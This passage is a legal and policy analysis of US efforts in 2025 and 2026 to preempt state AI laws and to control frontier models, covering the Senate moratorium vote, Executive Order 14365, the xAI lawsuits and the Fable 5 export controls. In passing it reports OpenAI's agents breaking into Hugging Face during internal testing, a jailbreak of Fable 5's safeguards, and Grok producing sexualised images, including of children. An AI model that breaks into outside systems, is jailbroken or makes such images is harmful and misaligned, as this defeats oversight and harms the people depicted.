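Refusing the money would have cost a state little, however. Split equally among the fifty states, $500 million comes to $10 million each, a small price for California to keep its own AI laws. Accepting the money was riskier because, if the state then broke the pause, the Commerce Department could have canceled "grant funds awarded" to it under the draft, which didn't clearly limit this to the new funds.

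The deal collapsed during a 27-hour session of votes on amendments. Blackburn withdrew from it, warning that the provision "could allow Big Tech to continue to exploit kids, creators, and conservatives", and proposed an amendment to remove the provision, which Cantwell co-sponsored. The amendment passed 99 to 1 shortly after 4 a.m. on 1 July, according to the Daily Caller News Foundation. The Senate then passed the rest of the budget bill 51 to 50, with the vice president breaking the tie.

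### What the 99 to 1 vote shows

Some of the 99 senators who voted to remove the moratorium may still have favored preempting state AI laws. Cruz, who had led the effort to pass it, voted for removal too, MeriTalk reported. Removal took only a simple majority, so four Republican votes were enough if every Democrat voted for it. Once the compromise had failed, senators who still supported the moratorium could expect to lose, and had little reason to go on record for something unpopular. *Ted Cruz plan to punish states that regulate AI shot down* quotes remarks from The Hill in which Cruz admitted that many colleagues "would prefer not to vote on this matter". The one senator who voted to keep the moratorium, Thom Tillis of North Carolina, had just announced that he would not run for re-election.

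Those who did object had different reasons. Axios (2025) reported that some Republicans thought their own states had valuable AI laws, while others worried about losing broadband grants. Blackburn wanted Congress to pass federal laws on children's safety and privacy first, and was willing to let those laws preempt state ones. Cantwell hoped the vote would clear the way for a national framework. Alvarez, who opposes preemption, also concludes that the moratorium failed because of how Cruz drafted it to fit the budget rules, rather than because nearly all senators reject a ban.

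The vote is better evidence about this particular bargain, which offered states a small amount of money and no federal protections. Opposition to the Senate proposal extended well beyond Democrats in Washington and included 40 state attorneys general and 17 Republican governors, according to Inside Privacy, a blog by the law firm Covington.

### The second attempt, through the defence bill

Congress passes a defence bill every year, and members often attach unrelated measures to it because few of them want to vote against it. On 17 November 2025, Steve Scalise, the Republican majority leader in the House, said party leaders were considering adding preemption of state AI laws to the bill. President Trump backed the idea the next day and called for "one Federal Standard instead of a patchwork of 50 State Regulatory Regimes", as Quinlan (2025) reported in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt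 state enforcement of AI laws*.

The defence bill was not subject to the Byrd rule, but it needed 60 votes in the Senate, and so Democratic support. Brian Schatz, a Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, called the proposal "a poison pill". More than 70 House Democrats signed a letter against it, released by Representative Matsui's office (2025). They objected in particular to blocking state laws when no meaningful federal protections existed. One of them, Lori Trahan, later co-wrote the draft Great American AI Act, which combines preemption with federal rules. This suggests that some signatories objected more to the lack of federal rules than to preemption itself.

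On 2 December, Scalise told reporters that the defence bill "wasn't the best place" for the measure and that Republicans were looking at other options, according to Bloomberg Government's *Tech Industry Drive to Block State AI Laws Hits Wall in Congress* (2025). He didn't explain further, but Transformer's *Another preemption defeat shows the AI industry is fighting a losing battle* credits the defeat to an alliance that included child-safety groups, AI safety advocates, Steve Bannon on the right and Bernie Sanders on the left. Its members disagreed about much else, but all opposed a blanket moratorium without a strong federal alternative. On 11 December, the president signed his executive order against state AI laws.

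### The case for one national rule

Supporters of preemption often begin with the cost of compliance. State legislators introduced more than 1,000 AI bills in 2025, and a company that sells software nationwide must track those that become law. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group for technology companies, estimated that a ten-year moratorium would benefit the federal budget by $600 billion by 2035. The group expected the money to come from cheaper government purchasing and from taxes on an AI-driven productivity boom, S&P Global (2025) reported.

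The association represents companies that would benefit from the pause, so there is reason to be cautious about its figure. The tax revenue depends on how much state laws would otherwise slow the boom, which the two sides dispute. The estimate also covers only the federal budget, so it leaves out any harm to the public that state laws would prevent.

Compliance cost is a weak argument against the frontier laws in particular. They apply mainly to large developers, and they are so similar that a developer can reuse most of its compliance work from one state in another. Alvarez concedes that smaller firms may be right to object to the expense of differing state rules, but frontier laws add little to that expense for those firms.

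The interstate argument is stronger. A developer usually offers the same model across the country, so a rule made in California can affect a product used in Ohio, whose residents have no vote in California. "You can't have a patchwork of 50 states," Senator Bernie Moreno, an Ohio Republican, said in Fortune (2025). This is a good reason for Congress to write a national rule, but a poor reason to block state laws without one. The moratorium would have taken away California voters' say over AI safety without giving Ohio's voters any more.

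President Trump also argued that China would "easily catch us in the AI race" without a single federal standard. State laws could affect that race if they delayed important models or diverted many researchers. The laws in force seem far from doing either, since none requires a developer to get approval before releasing a model. House Democrats noted in their letter that Anthropic endorsed SB 53 and that OpenAI and Meta welcomed parts of it. Supporters of preemption can fairly answer that a state might later pass a much stricter bill, as New York's legislature did in June 2025.

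### The case for state action

States can usually act sooner than Congress. California enacted SB 53 three months after the Senate vote, and two more states have followed, while Congress has still passed no frontier statute. Alvarez adds that ten years is a very long time in AI, because large language models did not exist a decade before the moratorium was proposed. But acting quickly can produce unstable rules. New York replaced its first frontier law within months of enacting it, and companies may reasonably want legislators to settle on a rule before they have to comply.

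Opponents of the moratorium mainly argued that there was no federal substitute for the state laws. The House Democrats cited a Gallup survey in which 80 percent of US adults, including 79 percent of Republicans, wanted the government to maintain rules for AI safety and data security. The result shows support for rules but does not settle whether the federal government or the states should write them. A defender could argue that the moratorium would give Congress time to write a good national law.

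The problem with that defence is that a pause would weaken Congress's bargaining position. While states can regulate, AI companies have a reason to accept federal duties in exchange for a single set of rules. If Congress grants the pause first, they already have much of what they wanted and can resist the duties. Alvarez points to privacy law, where technology companies complained about differing state rules but often opposed federal bills that would have replaced them. The two defeats in 2025 may already have changed the industry's position. Nathan Leamer runs a group funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman. Transformer noted that, late in the defence-bill fight, he endorsed a federal framework that would have seemed too broad six months earlier.

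States can also try different policies and learn from the results. Utah has chosen light rules that let companies test products under supervision, while Colorado and California have gone further. This experimentation works less well for frontier models. A developer that sells one model everywhere may follow the strictest state's rule, which leaves no unregulated state to compare with, and a catastrophe would not stay inside the state whose policy failed. Some useful comparisons are still possible. From 2028, for instance, Illinois's audits may reveal that developers failed to follow their safety frameworks, which California would miss because it requires no audit.

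## The executive branch's campaign against state AI laws

President Trump signed Executive Order 14365 on 11 December 2025, nine days after House leaders gave up on putting preemption in the defence bill. An order cannot cancel state laws, so this one uses lawsuits, federal grants and regulators to discourage them. By late November 2026, no court had ruled against a state AI law as a result.

In the order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), Trump argued that AI companies "must be free to innovate without cumbersome regulation" to win a race with the country's adversaries. He said states were creating "a patchwork of 50 different regulatory regimes", which was hardest on start-ups, and making companies "embed ideological bias within models". He also said some state laws "impermissibly regulate beyond State borders". Trump wanted Congress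 to replace the state laws he objected to with a "minimally burdensome national standard", and wanted federal agencies to act against the most onerous ones until it did.

These complaints fit the frontier laws poorly, because those laws mostly exempt start-ups and do not prescribe a model's answers. The order never mentions catastrophic risk, and the only state law it names is a Colorado law on discrimination by AI systems. But it targets any state AI law inconsistent with a policy of "global AI dominance" through light national rules, a category broad enough to include SB 53.

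| Instrument | Deadline | Legal power | Latest known position |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Litigation Task Force | 10 January 2026 | The attorney general's power to bring and join lawsuits | Set up on 9 January; the Justice Department has since made filings against Colorado and Minnesota laws |
| Commerce Department list of "onerous" state laws | 11 March 2026 | A statute on the department's role in communications policy | Unpublished on 24 April |
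| Conditions on leftover broadband money | 11 March 2026 | The broadband programme's statute | States still waiting for full guidance on 30 September |
| Conditions on other grants | None | Each grant programme's own statute | Left to each agency to assess |
| Federal Communications Commission (FCC) proceeding on a disclosure standard | 90 days after the Commerce list | None named in the order | The chair promised to open one |
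| Federal Trade Commission (FTC) policy statement | 11 March 2026 | The federal ban on deceptive business practices | Proposed on 1 July; not final on 29 November |

### Lawsuits and the Commerce Clause

The Justice Department's AI Litigation Task Force has the sole job of challenging state AI laws. The attorney general's memo creating it, *Artificial Intelligence Litigation Task Force* (Justice Department, 2026), repeats the president's argument about a patchwork of state regimes. *Justice Department creates new task force to police AI misuse* (Dille, 2026) reports that the department set up a separate task force in November 2026 to coordinate criminal and civil enforcement against the misuse of AI.

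JD Supra's *Inside the DOJ's New AI Litigation Task Force* describes a slow process in which the Commerce Department refers a state law to the task force, the Justice Department sues, and a court blocks the law. The referral is optional, because the order lets the task force challenge laws that Commerce has not listed. Companies must keep obeying the state law until a court blocks it.

One of the two main arguments the order suggests for court is that existing federal regulations preempt the state laws. This argument is hard to make for laws on frontier models, because Congress has passed no statute on those models and there are few federal rules for a state law to conflict with.

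The other argument is that state AI laws unconstitutionally regulate interstate commerce. Courts have long inferred from Congress's power over interstate commerce that states may not unduly obstruct that commerce, even where Congress has not legislated. This doctrine is called the dormant Commerce Clause. Courts almost always strike down state laws that favour local businesses over outsiders. Under the test the Supreme Court set out in *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970), they strike down a law that treats both alike only if its burden on interstate commerce is clearly excessive in relation to its local benefits.

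*National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023) made such challenges harder. California had banned the sale of pork from the offspring of tightly confined sows, even from farms in other states. Nearly all the pork sold in California comes from other states, so farmers elsewhere bore most of the cost. The producers conceded that the law did not discriminate against out-of-state businesses, but argued that a state law may not have the practical effect of controlling business beyond the state's borders. All nine justices refused to adopt that as a general rule. The producers also lost on the *Pike* test, but only by 5 to 4 and without a majority agreeing on the reasons. Six justices made clear that courts may still weigh a law's burdens against its benefits.

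Trump's complaint about laws that reach beyond state borders resembles the argument that the Court rejected. The frontier laws treat in-state and out-of-state developers alike, so a challenger would probably have to show an excessive burden on interstate commerce. The burden of writing frameworks and reporting incidents seems small compared with the benefit of preventing mass deaths, although a judge could doubt how many deaths these requirements would prevent. A challenge would be stronger if two states imposed contradictory duties, or if one state made developers redesign a model that they sell everywhere.

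### The Commerce list and the broadband money

The Commerce Department's list was meant to support the other instruments by showing the task force which laws were worth challenging, determining which states lost broadband money, and triggering the FCC's deadline. The department missed its deadline and had not announced a list by 24 April, according to Axios' *Trump's missed AI deadlines* (2026). Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026), a review of the campaign published on 29 November, does not mention a list. A list would not by itself have legal force against a state.

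The money at stake comes from BEAD, the broadband programme that Senator Cruz had tried to use for the moratorium. The administration cut the cost of building the networks, which left about $21 billion of "non-deployment funds". The order directed the Commerce Department to make states with onerous AI laws ineligible for this money "to the maximum extent allowed by Federal law".

The NTIA, the Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, has repeatedly put off explaining how states may use the funds. Broadband Breakfast's *NTIA Needs More Time to Issue Guidance on Non-Deployment Funding* (2026) reported the first delay on 6 March. On 30 June the agency's head promised guidance "this summer", according to Roll Call's *Billions in rural broadband funds still on hold* (2026). In September the NTIA assigned some of the money to a new bidding round and left other uses for a later update, according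 to *Some Remaining BEAD Funds to be Used on New Bidding Round* (Neenan, 2026). A day later, *More Non-Deployment Guidance Not Coming Soon, NTIA Says* (Neenan, 2026) reported that the agency did not expect to issue further guidance soon. States were still waiting on 30 September, according to *Senators Press NTIA on BEAD Non-Deployment Funds* (Keith, 2026). The delay may itself discourage legislation, because a state considering an AI law cannot tell what the law would cost it.

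If Commerce did withhold money over AI laws, states could sue. In *South Dakota v. Dole* (1987), the leading case on grant conditions, the Supreme Court let Congress withhold 5 percent of certain highway funds from states that allowed people under 21 to buy alcohol. Under *Dole*, a condition must serve the general welfare, be clear enough for states to know what they are accepting, relate to the purpose of the programme, and not require anything unconstitutional. Congress also may not offer so much money that states have no real choice. The Court found that Congress had done this in *NFIB v. Sebelius* (2012), where a state that refused to expand Medicaid could have lost more than 10 percent of its whole budget.

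The coercion argument would probably fail, because $21 billion spread over the 56 states and territories in the programme is a one-time payment of about $375 million each. States would have a stronger argument that they had no clear notice of the condition, because the 2021 statute that created BEAD does not mention AI laws, and states made their plans long before the president's order. They could also argue that AI safety has little to do with laying cable. To meet that objection, the order directs Commerce to explain how differing AI laws threaten the networks and the AI services that depend on them.

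The states' best argument is that an agency needs authorisation from Congress to add a condition to a grant. The condition must also meet the limits that *Dole* and *NFIB* place on Congress's own grant conditions. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a similar condition on BEAD money. The vote suggests that even the condition's supporters thought they needed a new law, though it does not settle what the 2021 statute means. House Energy and Commerce Democrats (2026) told the NTIA that withholding the funds over AI laws would be "blatantly unlawful" impoundment, meaning a refusal to spend money as Congress directed.

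The order also directs every agency to consider conditions on its discretionary grants. A state with a conflicting AI law might have to sign a binding agreement not to enforce it while receiving a grant. This could be difficult to arrange for the frontier AI laws in California, New York and Illinois. In those states the attorney general enforces the laws and is elected separately from the governor, so a state agency that wanted a grant might be unable to promise non-enforcement.

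### The two regulators

An agency can preempt state law only within its statutory powers. Since *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), judges decide for themselves what a statute authorises, rather than deferring to an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous one. The FCC and the FTC would therefore have to persuade a court that an old statute covers AI.

The FCC's task bears most directly on the frontier laws. The order directs the FCC chair to open a proceeding on whether to adopt a federal "reporting and disclosure standard for AI models" that would override conflicting state laws. SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 mostly require reporting and disclosure. The order cites a statute for the Commerce and FTC tasks but none for the FCC's.

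Before the order, FCC chair Brendan Carr had raised the idea of blocking "heavy handed" state AI laws, but experts doubted that the agency, which regulates communications networks, could do so, according to Route Fifty's *FCC chair floats preempting state AI laws* (2025). The FCC had already raised state AI laws in an inquiry about obstacles to building wired networks. In response, the privacy group EPIC (2026) and its allies objected that Congress had not given the FCC jurisdiction over these laws. Attorneys general from 23 jurisdictions told the FCC that their AI laws were not "remotely related to limiting the entry or operation of telecommunications networks", as quoted in Duane Morris' *23 State Attorneys General Urge FCC to Stand Down on AI Preemption*.

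A loose connection between AI and the internet might not give the FCC authority to preempt state AI laws. The FCC classifies broadband as an information service, over which it has little regulatory power. In *Mozilla v. FCC* (2019), a federal appeals court held that the agency could not impose a blanket ban on state broadband rules after giving up its own main power to regulate broadband. Public Knowledge's *Can the FCC Preempt State Laws on AI?* argues that the FCC's position on AI is weaker still, because it has never claimed authority over AI. Carr nevertheless said, "We're going to initiate a proceeding. We're open-minded on where that goes," FedScoop reported. The order's 90-day deadline for opening the proceeding does not start until Commerce publishes its list.

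The FTC enforces a ban on deceptive business practices that covers AI companies. On 1 July 2026 it voted 2 to 0 to seek comments on a proposed policy statement about AI accuracy. Under the proposal, a law like Colorado's would be "impliedly preempted to the extent it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme."

*FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026), by the law firm Arnold & Porter, sets out the reasoning, which starts from what users expect. Suppose an employer uses an AI system to rank job applicants and assumes that the rankings put the best candidates first. The developer fears liability under state law if the rankings disadvantage one racial group, so it adjusts them without telling the employer. The FTC could call that deceptive, and it would not accept compliance with state law as an excuse. If a state law required the deception, no company could obey both laws, and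 federal law would override the state law.

A gap in the theory is that the developer can tell the employer about the adjustment. The FTC accepts that an honest and prominent disclosure can prevent deception, so the developer can usually comply with both laws unless the state forbids that disclosure. Arnold & Porter notes that the FTC might instead argue that state law obstructs the purpose of federal law by pushing developers towards changes that are hard to disclose fully.

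A policy statement also lacks the force of a regulation. It explains how the agency reads the statute, but a court would still have to find that the statute itself conflicts with a state law. EFF (2026), a digital rights group, argued that the proposal would breach the First Amendment by letting the commission judge which AI outputs are accurate enough. The theory hardly applies to the frontier laws, since a duty to publish a safety framework does not require a developer to mislead anyone.

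### The Colorado case

Colorado's 2024 AI Act would have required developers and users of AI systems to take care to prevent "algorithmic discrimination" in decisions such as hiring and lending. Elon Musk's company xAI sued on 9 April 2026 to block the law before it took effect on 30 June, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado's Algorithmic Discrimination Law*. The Justice Department joined the case on 24 April. Its intervention appears to have been the first federal attempt to invalidate a state AI law since the order, according to Proskauer's *Federal Government Intervenes in Case Seeking to Invalidate Colorado AI Law*.

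The department relied on the Equal Protection Clause, which forbids states to deny anyone the equal protection of the laws, rather than leading with interstate commerce or preemption. One reason may be that a 1964 civil rights statute lets the attorney general join private suits that raise equal protection claims about race or sex.

The Justice Department's claim had two parts, as Cooper, Weaver and colleagues explain in *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*. First, it argued that Colorado compelled discrimination. The law covered unintentional disparate impact, where a neutral-looking system produces worse results for one group, and the department argued that a developer could avoid liability only by adjusting its system according to race or sex. Second, it argued that Colorado allowed discrimination by exempting some practices meant to increase diversity. The department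 said that such laws make companies "infect" their products. David Sacks, the president's AI adviser, said that "AI models should not be required to alter truthful output to comply with DEI," according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026).

The first part would be hard to win. A lender can often reduce disparate impact without considering anyone's race, for instance by dropping a factor that does little to predict repayment. Federal employment and housing law also contain disparate-impact rules, so a broad ruling against Colorado would cast doubt on them too. The second part was easier to argue, because the exemption was in the statute's text. But a court that agreed could have struck down only the exemption.

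No court decided either point. On 14 May, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement law based mainly on giving people notice, Broadband Breakfast reported. EPIC complained that the new law removed many important safety and testing requirements. Courts normally dismiss a challenge to a law that the legislature has replaced, unless the new version does the same harm, so the replacement removed most of the dispute.

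The administration could count this as a success, since the only law named in the order was gone. It is unclear how much the lawsuit contributed. Colorado's politicians were already trying to amend and postpone the law when xAI sued, and businesses had been lobbying against it since 2024. The federal government still objected to the revised law, which the FTC used in July as its main example of a potentially preempted statute.

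### The Minnesota case

Minnesota's law bans "nudification" tools, which use AI to turn ordinary photographs of people into sexual images. It passed both chambers almost unanimously, and Governor Tim Walz signed it in May 2026. xAI sued on 29 July. A judge denied its request to block the law, which took effect on 1 August. The Justice Department then filed a statement of interest, a brief that lets the federal government give its views without becoming a party, according to Raw Story's *Trump DOJ sides with Elon Musk in fight against nudify ban* (2026).

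The department cited the president's order and compared Minnesota's definitions with those in federal law on intimate images. Minnesota's definitions cover more parts of the body, including the inner thigh and the breast. According to the brief, the state law would cover an AI-generated picture of a shirtless man in a swimming pool, while the federal law would not. The department also warned states against "excessive measures that hinder American national and economic security".

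Minnesota's law is broader than the federal law, which might support an argument that it restricts too much lawful expression, but that difference does not by itself show preemption. A company can obey both laws by following the stricter one, so the department would have to show that Congress meant its own definition to be a ceiling on state laws. The link to national security is also weak for a tool of this kind.

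Minnesota's attorney general, Keith Ellison, moved to dismiss xAI's suit the next day and pointed to the record of Grok, xAI's model. The Center for Countering Digital Hate estimated that Grok had produced 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 of children.

Trump's order says the national framework should protect children, and it tells his advisers not to propose preempting state child-safety laws. That exemption applies only to their proposals to Congress and does not restrict the task force, so the department could oppose Minnesota's law without breaching the order.

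### Whether anyone has challenged a frontier law

Nobody appears to have challenged SB 53, the RAISE Act or SB 315 in court. The evidence is a lack of reports, as nobody has published a check of every court's docket. The Justice Department's known filings against state AI laws concern discrimination and sexual images. In both cases, it supported a suit that xAI had already brought. The department has had eleven months to challenge SB 53, which has been in force since 1 January 2026.

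The Justice Department may find no company willing to bring a lawsuit it could join against state frontier AI laws. Anthropic endorsed California's SB 53, and OpenAI asked the state to strengthen it after the Hugging Face break-in. The department could sue alone, but its equal-protection argument would not help, because the frontier laws do not regulate how AI systems treat different groups.

The more serious threat is a challenge under the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to compel speech. The order directed Commerce to identify state laws that may unconstitutionally compel developers to disclose or report information. The frontier laws consist largely of disclosure and reporting requirements, so a successful challenge could remove most of their content.

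Courts generally allow states to require companies to disclose factual and uncontroversial information about their products. They are stricter when a state makes a company give its views on a disputed subject. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the federal appeals court that covers California blocked parts of a state law that required social media companies to report how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech and disinformation. An AI developer could argue that requiring a safety framework likewise forces it to take a position on the contested question of how likely its models are to cause a catastrophe.

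California could answer that a framework describes the developer's own safety practices, which the developer chooses, much as other dangerous industries must describe theirs. California seems to have the better argument on incident reports, which are mostly factual. Its argument is weaker for published risk assessments, which require the developer's judgment. A court might uphold the duty to report incidents but strike down the duty to publish risk assessments.

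### Pressure on Republican states

The administration got a quicker result in Utah without using any legal power. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative, proposed a frontier AI bill that would have required companies to publish safety protocols, report incidents and protect employees who disclose problems. The administration sent a letter opposing the bill, which then died in the state senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

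A letter like this works best on politicians who need the president's goodwill, so it is less useful in California, New York and Illinois, where Democrats control the legislatures. It does not always work on Republicans either. Governor Ron DeSantis of Florida had publicly said that an executive order could not stop state legislatures from acting. In September 2026 Utah's Republican governor, Spencer Cox, called for mandatory safety reports and whistleblower protection, two of the main elements of Fiefia's bill. Cox wanted Congress to set a national framework. The president was meanwhile calling concerns about AI a "HOAX" (Gehrke, 2026, *As Trump bashes AI guardrails, Utah governor calls for whistleblower protection*).

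States have continued to legislate. New York and Illinois have both enacted their frontier AI laws since the president's order. Colorado is the clearest example of a state retreating, but its law addressed discrimination rather than catastrophic risk.

In Utah, Fiefia has since defeated a sitting state senator and is about to join the Senate, where the bill failed. Fiefia plans to reintroduce the bill in the coming session, according to *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026). Utah lawmakers are also considering whether to require independent audits and how to prevent conflicts of interest when companies choose and pay their own auditors.

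## How the federal executive controls frontier models without a dedicated law

The administration began restricting frontier models itself while it was pressing states not to regulate AI. No federal statute sets how much risk a developer may create, so officials decide case by case, using powers that Congress granted for other purposes or asking companies to cooperate. Officials have not published the level of risk at which they will act.

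### From a reporting duty to voluntary tests

President Biden's October 2023 order on AI contained the closest thing to a binding federal rule on frontier models. Section 4.2 relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives the president powers over industry for national defence. The section required developers to tell the government when they trained a model using more than 10^26 operations, how they protected its weights, and how it performed in safety tests. The order did not allow officials to block a model. The reporting requirement ended when President Trump revoked the order in January 2025 (Mondaq, 2026).

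The remaining control was voluntary testing by CAISI, which began under Biden as the AI Safety Institute. CAISI signs agreements with developers to evaluate their models before release, mainly for risks involving cyberattacks, biological threats and chemical weapons (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026). In May 2026 it added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI (Axios, *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*, 2026). CAISI cannot demand a model or stop its release, even if tests show that the model is dangerous. Bills in Congress would give it legal powers.

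### Mythos and the testing order

In April 2026 Anthropic announced that it was limiting the release of its Mythos Preview model because the model could find and exploit security flaws in software. The announcement alarmed Washington, according to NPR's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026). *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) reports that the White House had spent months dismissing concerns about AI and national security, but that senior officials then considered requiring developers to get approval before releasing models, as drug companies must for new drugs.

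The president chose something much weaker. He walked away from a draft order in May that would have given the government 90 days with each model, and signed one on 2 June that cut this to 30, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. The final text, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, sets up the following process:

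1. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which specialises in code-breaking and electronic spying, decides how capable a model must be at cyber operations to count as a "covered frontier model". The tests are classified.
2. A developer may ask the government whether a model it is building qualifies.
3. If it does, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners".
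4. The developer and the government choose those partners together, so that they can use the model to strengthen their defences before others get it.

The order says it does not authorise any mandatory licence or approval for new models. Ropes & Gray (2026) still considered the order a substantial change because it was the administration's first direct involvement in evaluating frontier models before release.

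The NSA's threshold determines which models the government reviews, but the order does not say what result should stop a release. The threshold covers only cyber capabilities, so a model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was mediocre at hacking would not meet it, though CAISI might still test that model under a separate agreement. Secrecy has a practical justification, because detailed hacking tests could help attackers, but it also prevents outsiders from checking whether officials apply the same threshold to every company.

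The administration finished the detailed framework by its August deadline, after Anthropic, OpenAI and Google commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that companies at a White House meeting on 4 August agreed to the arrangement. The White House had no plans to publish the framework, according to Forlini (2026).

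People briefed on the framework leaked some of its contents to Axios. *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) reports that the framework covers closed models with "state-of-the-art" capabilities and national security risks, but doesn't clearly define either term. It was also unclear whether a foreign government could be a trusted partner. Officials from several agencies would take part in the review, during which developers would limit their own employees' access to the model and log everyone who used it. The framework excludes open models, whose weights anyone can download. This exclusion is hard to justify on safety grounds, because a developer cannot recall an open model once people have copied it.

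### The Fable 5 export controls

Ten days after the president's order disclaimed any licensing requirement, the Commerce Department imposed one on a single company.

On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two versions of the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to selected partners for defensive cybersecurity. Researchers at Amazon then found a jailbreak, a way to get past some of Fable 5's safeguards. At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick.

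It was an "is informed" letter, a private notice that a company now needs a licence for particular exports. Commerce has regularly used such letters to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*. This one required a licence before any foreign national could use either model, in the United States or abroad. It applied even to Anthropic's foreign employees, though not to permanent US residents. Lutnick gave no reasons and threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026).

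Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone, including Americans, whom the letter did not restrict. *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Baran, 2026) reported that more than 100 cybersecurity researchers objected to the ban, saying it hampered legitimate defensive work. The letter made no exception for allies, even though Britain's AI Security Institute had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before the launch.

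The two sides disagreed about how serious the jailbreak was. According to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026), David Sacks, by then the president's former AI adviser, said that it could make a cyber weapon operable and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the technique had revealed a few minor, already known flaws. It later reported that every other model it tested, including some much weaker ones, could reproduce the single working exploit in Amazon's report. Anthropic's account is more detailed, but the company had a commercial interest in playing down the danger, and the government did not give its evidence in the letter.

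Lutnick eased the restrictions on 26 June by letting a group of approved organisations use Mythos 5 and by giving access to their foreign employees and Anthropic's. On 30 June he lifted the controls on both models. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99 percent of cases but also blocked harmless coding requests more often. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extremely strong. Fable 5 became available again on 1 July.

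Anthropic also promised to give the government earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, tell officials about serious jailbreaks, and supply computing power for their tests. Baran reported that Lutnick, in his letter of 30 June, cited commitments of this kind and reserved the right to reimpose the controls if Anthropic broke those commitments or circumstances changed. Lutnick said the department had worked with the company to "analyze and approve Fable 5", according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*.

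This put pressure on developers to join the voluntary testing programme. In July a member of Congress asked Jeffrey Kessler, the head of export controls at Commerce, how the government could get the next developer to come forward. Kessler answered that companies now knew the department had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" (S&P Global, 2026). OpenAI had already limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at the government's request, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026).

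### Was the Fable 5 order lawful?

Lutnick cited a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows temporary controls on emerging technology essential to national security. He also cited a regulation meant to keep technology from military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) accepts that Fable 5's reported hacking abilities gave officials a factual basis for concern about those services. But the firm calls it unprecedented to restrict every foreign person on that basis, whatever their country or purpose.

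A more basic objection is that using a model may not be an export. When an engineer in Toronto sends Fable 5 a question, the weights stay on a server and only an answer crosses the border. The Commerce Department advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software is not an export if no underlying technology or source code is transferred. In January 2026 the House passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that its members thought the department lacked that power.

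Commerce could reply that foreign rivals can copy a model's abilities through distillation, which means asking it huge numbers of questions and training their own model on the answers. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this unpersuasive. The rules on releasing technology to foreigners inside the United States cover source code, which programmers write and can read, but exclude the machine-readable version, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. By the same reasoning, the possibility of distillation probably does not make a chat with a model a controlled release.

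Rozenshtein suggests a better argument for the government. Export rules cover information needed to develop or use certain controlled items, including tools for cyberattacks, so some of a model's answers might count as controlled technology. That could justify requiring a licence for dangerous answers. But to justify banning all foreign use, the department would have to show that Anthropic's filters could not reliably stop such answers, which was the point in dispute.

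The government's position is strongest on the weights, which are the technology itself, and on foreign employees who handle them, but much weaker on ordinary users. Centre Law Group's *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* offers an interpretation more favourable to the government, in which officials use broad powers to stop a possible leak first and settle the technical dispute later. Acting quickly helps in an emergency, but it does not settle whether the statute covers remote access.

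No court ruled on the matter. Legion LegalTech, a US company with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June and dropped the case once access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. The department can therefore try the same method again, and a developer that receives a letter cannot be sure it would win in court.

Even if using export controls this way is lawful, they cover only part of the danger. They restrict foreign access, so a developer that found a way to verify nationality could keep selling a dangerous model to Americans. They also would not stop a company's American staff from training a model or testing it internally. A month later, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during internal testing, which a ban on foreign customers would not have prevented.

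### Two new task forces

On 4 October the president announced a "Super Intelligence Force", a week after meeting the leaders of the largest AI companies (CBS News, *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*, 2026). National intelligence director Jay Clayton and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission lead the force (Ruberry, *Trump unveils AI task force*, 2026). The president said the force would consult consumers, religious organisations, infrastructure operators and AI companies (Fortune, *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton*, 2026).

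The task force's leaders bring different powers. Clayton oversees the intelligence agencies, including the NSA, which can test models but cannot fine a developer. The FTC can act against companies that deceive the public, but it has no general power over catastrophic risk. The task force does not add to either agency's legal authority, so it can coordinate federal action but cannot by itself order a developer to stop.

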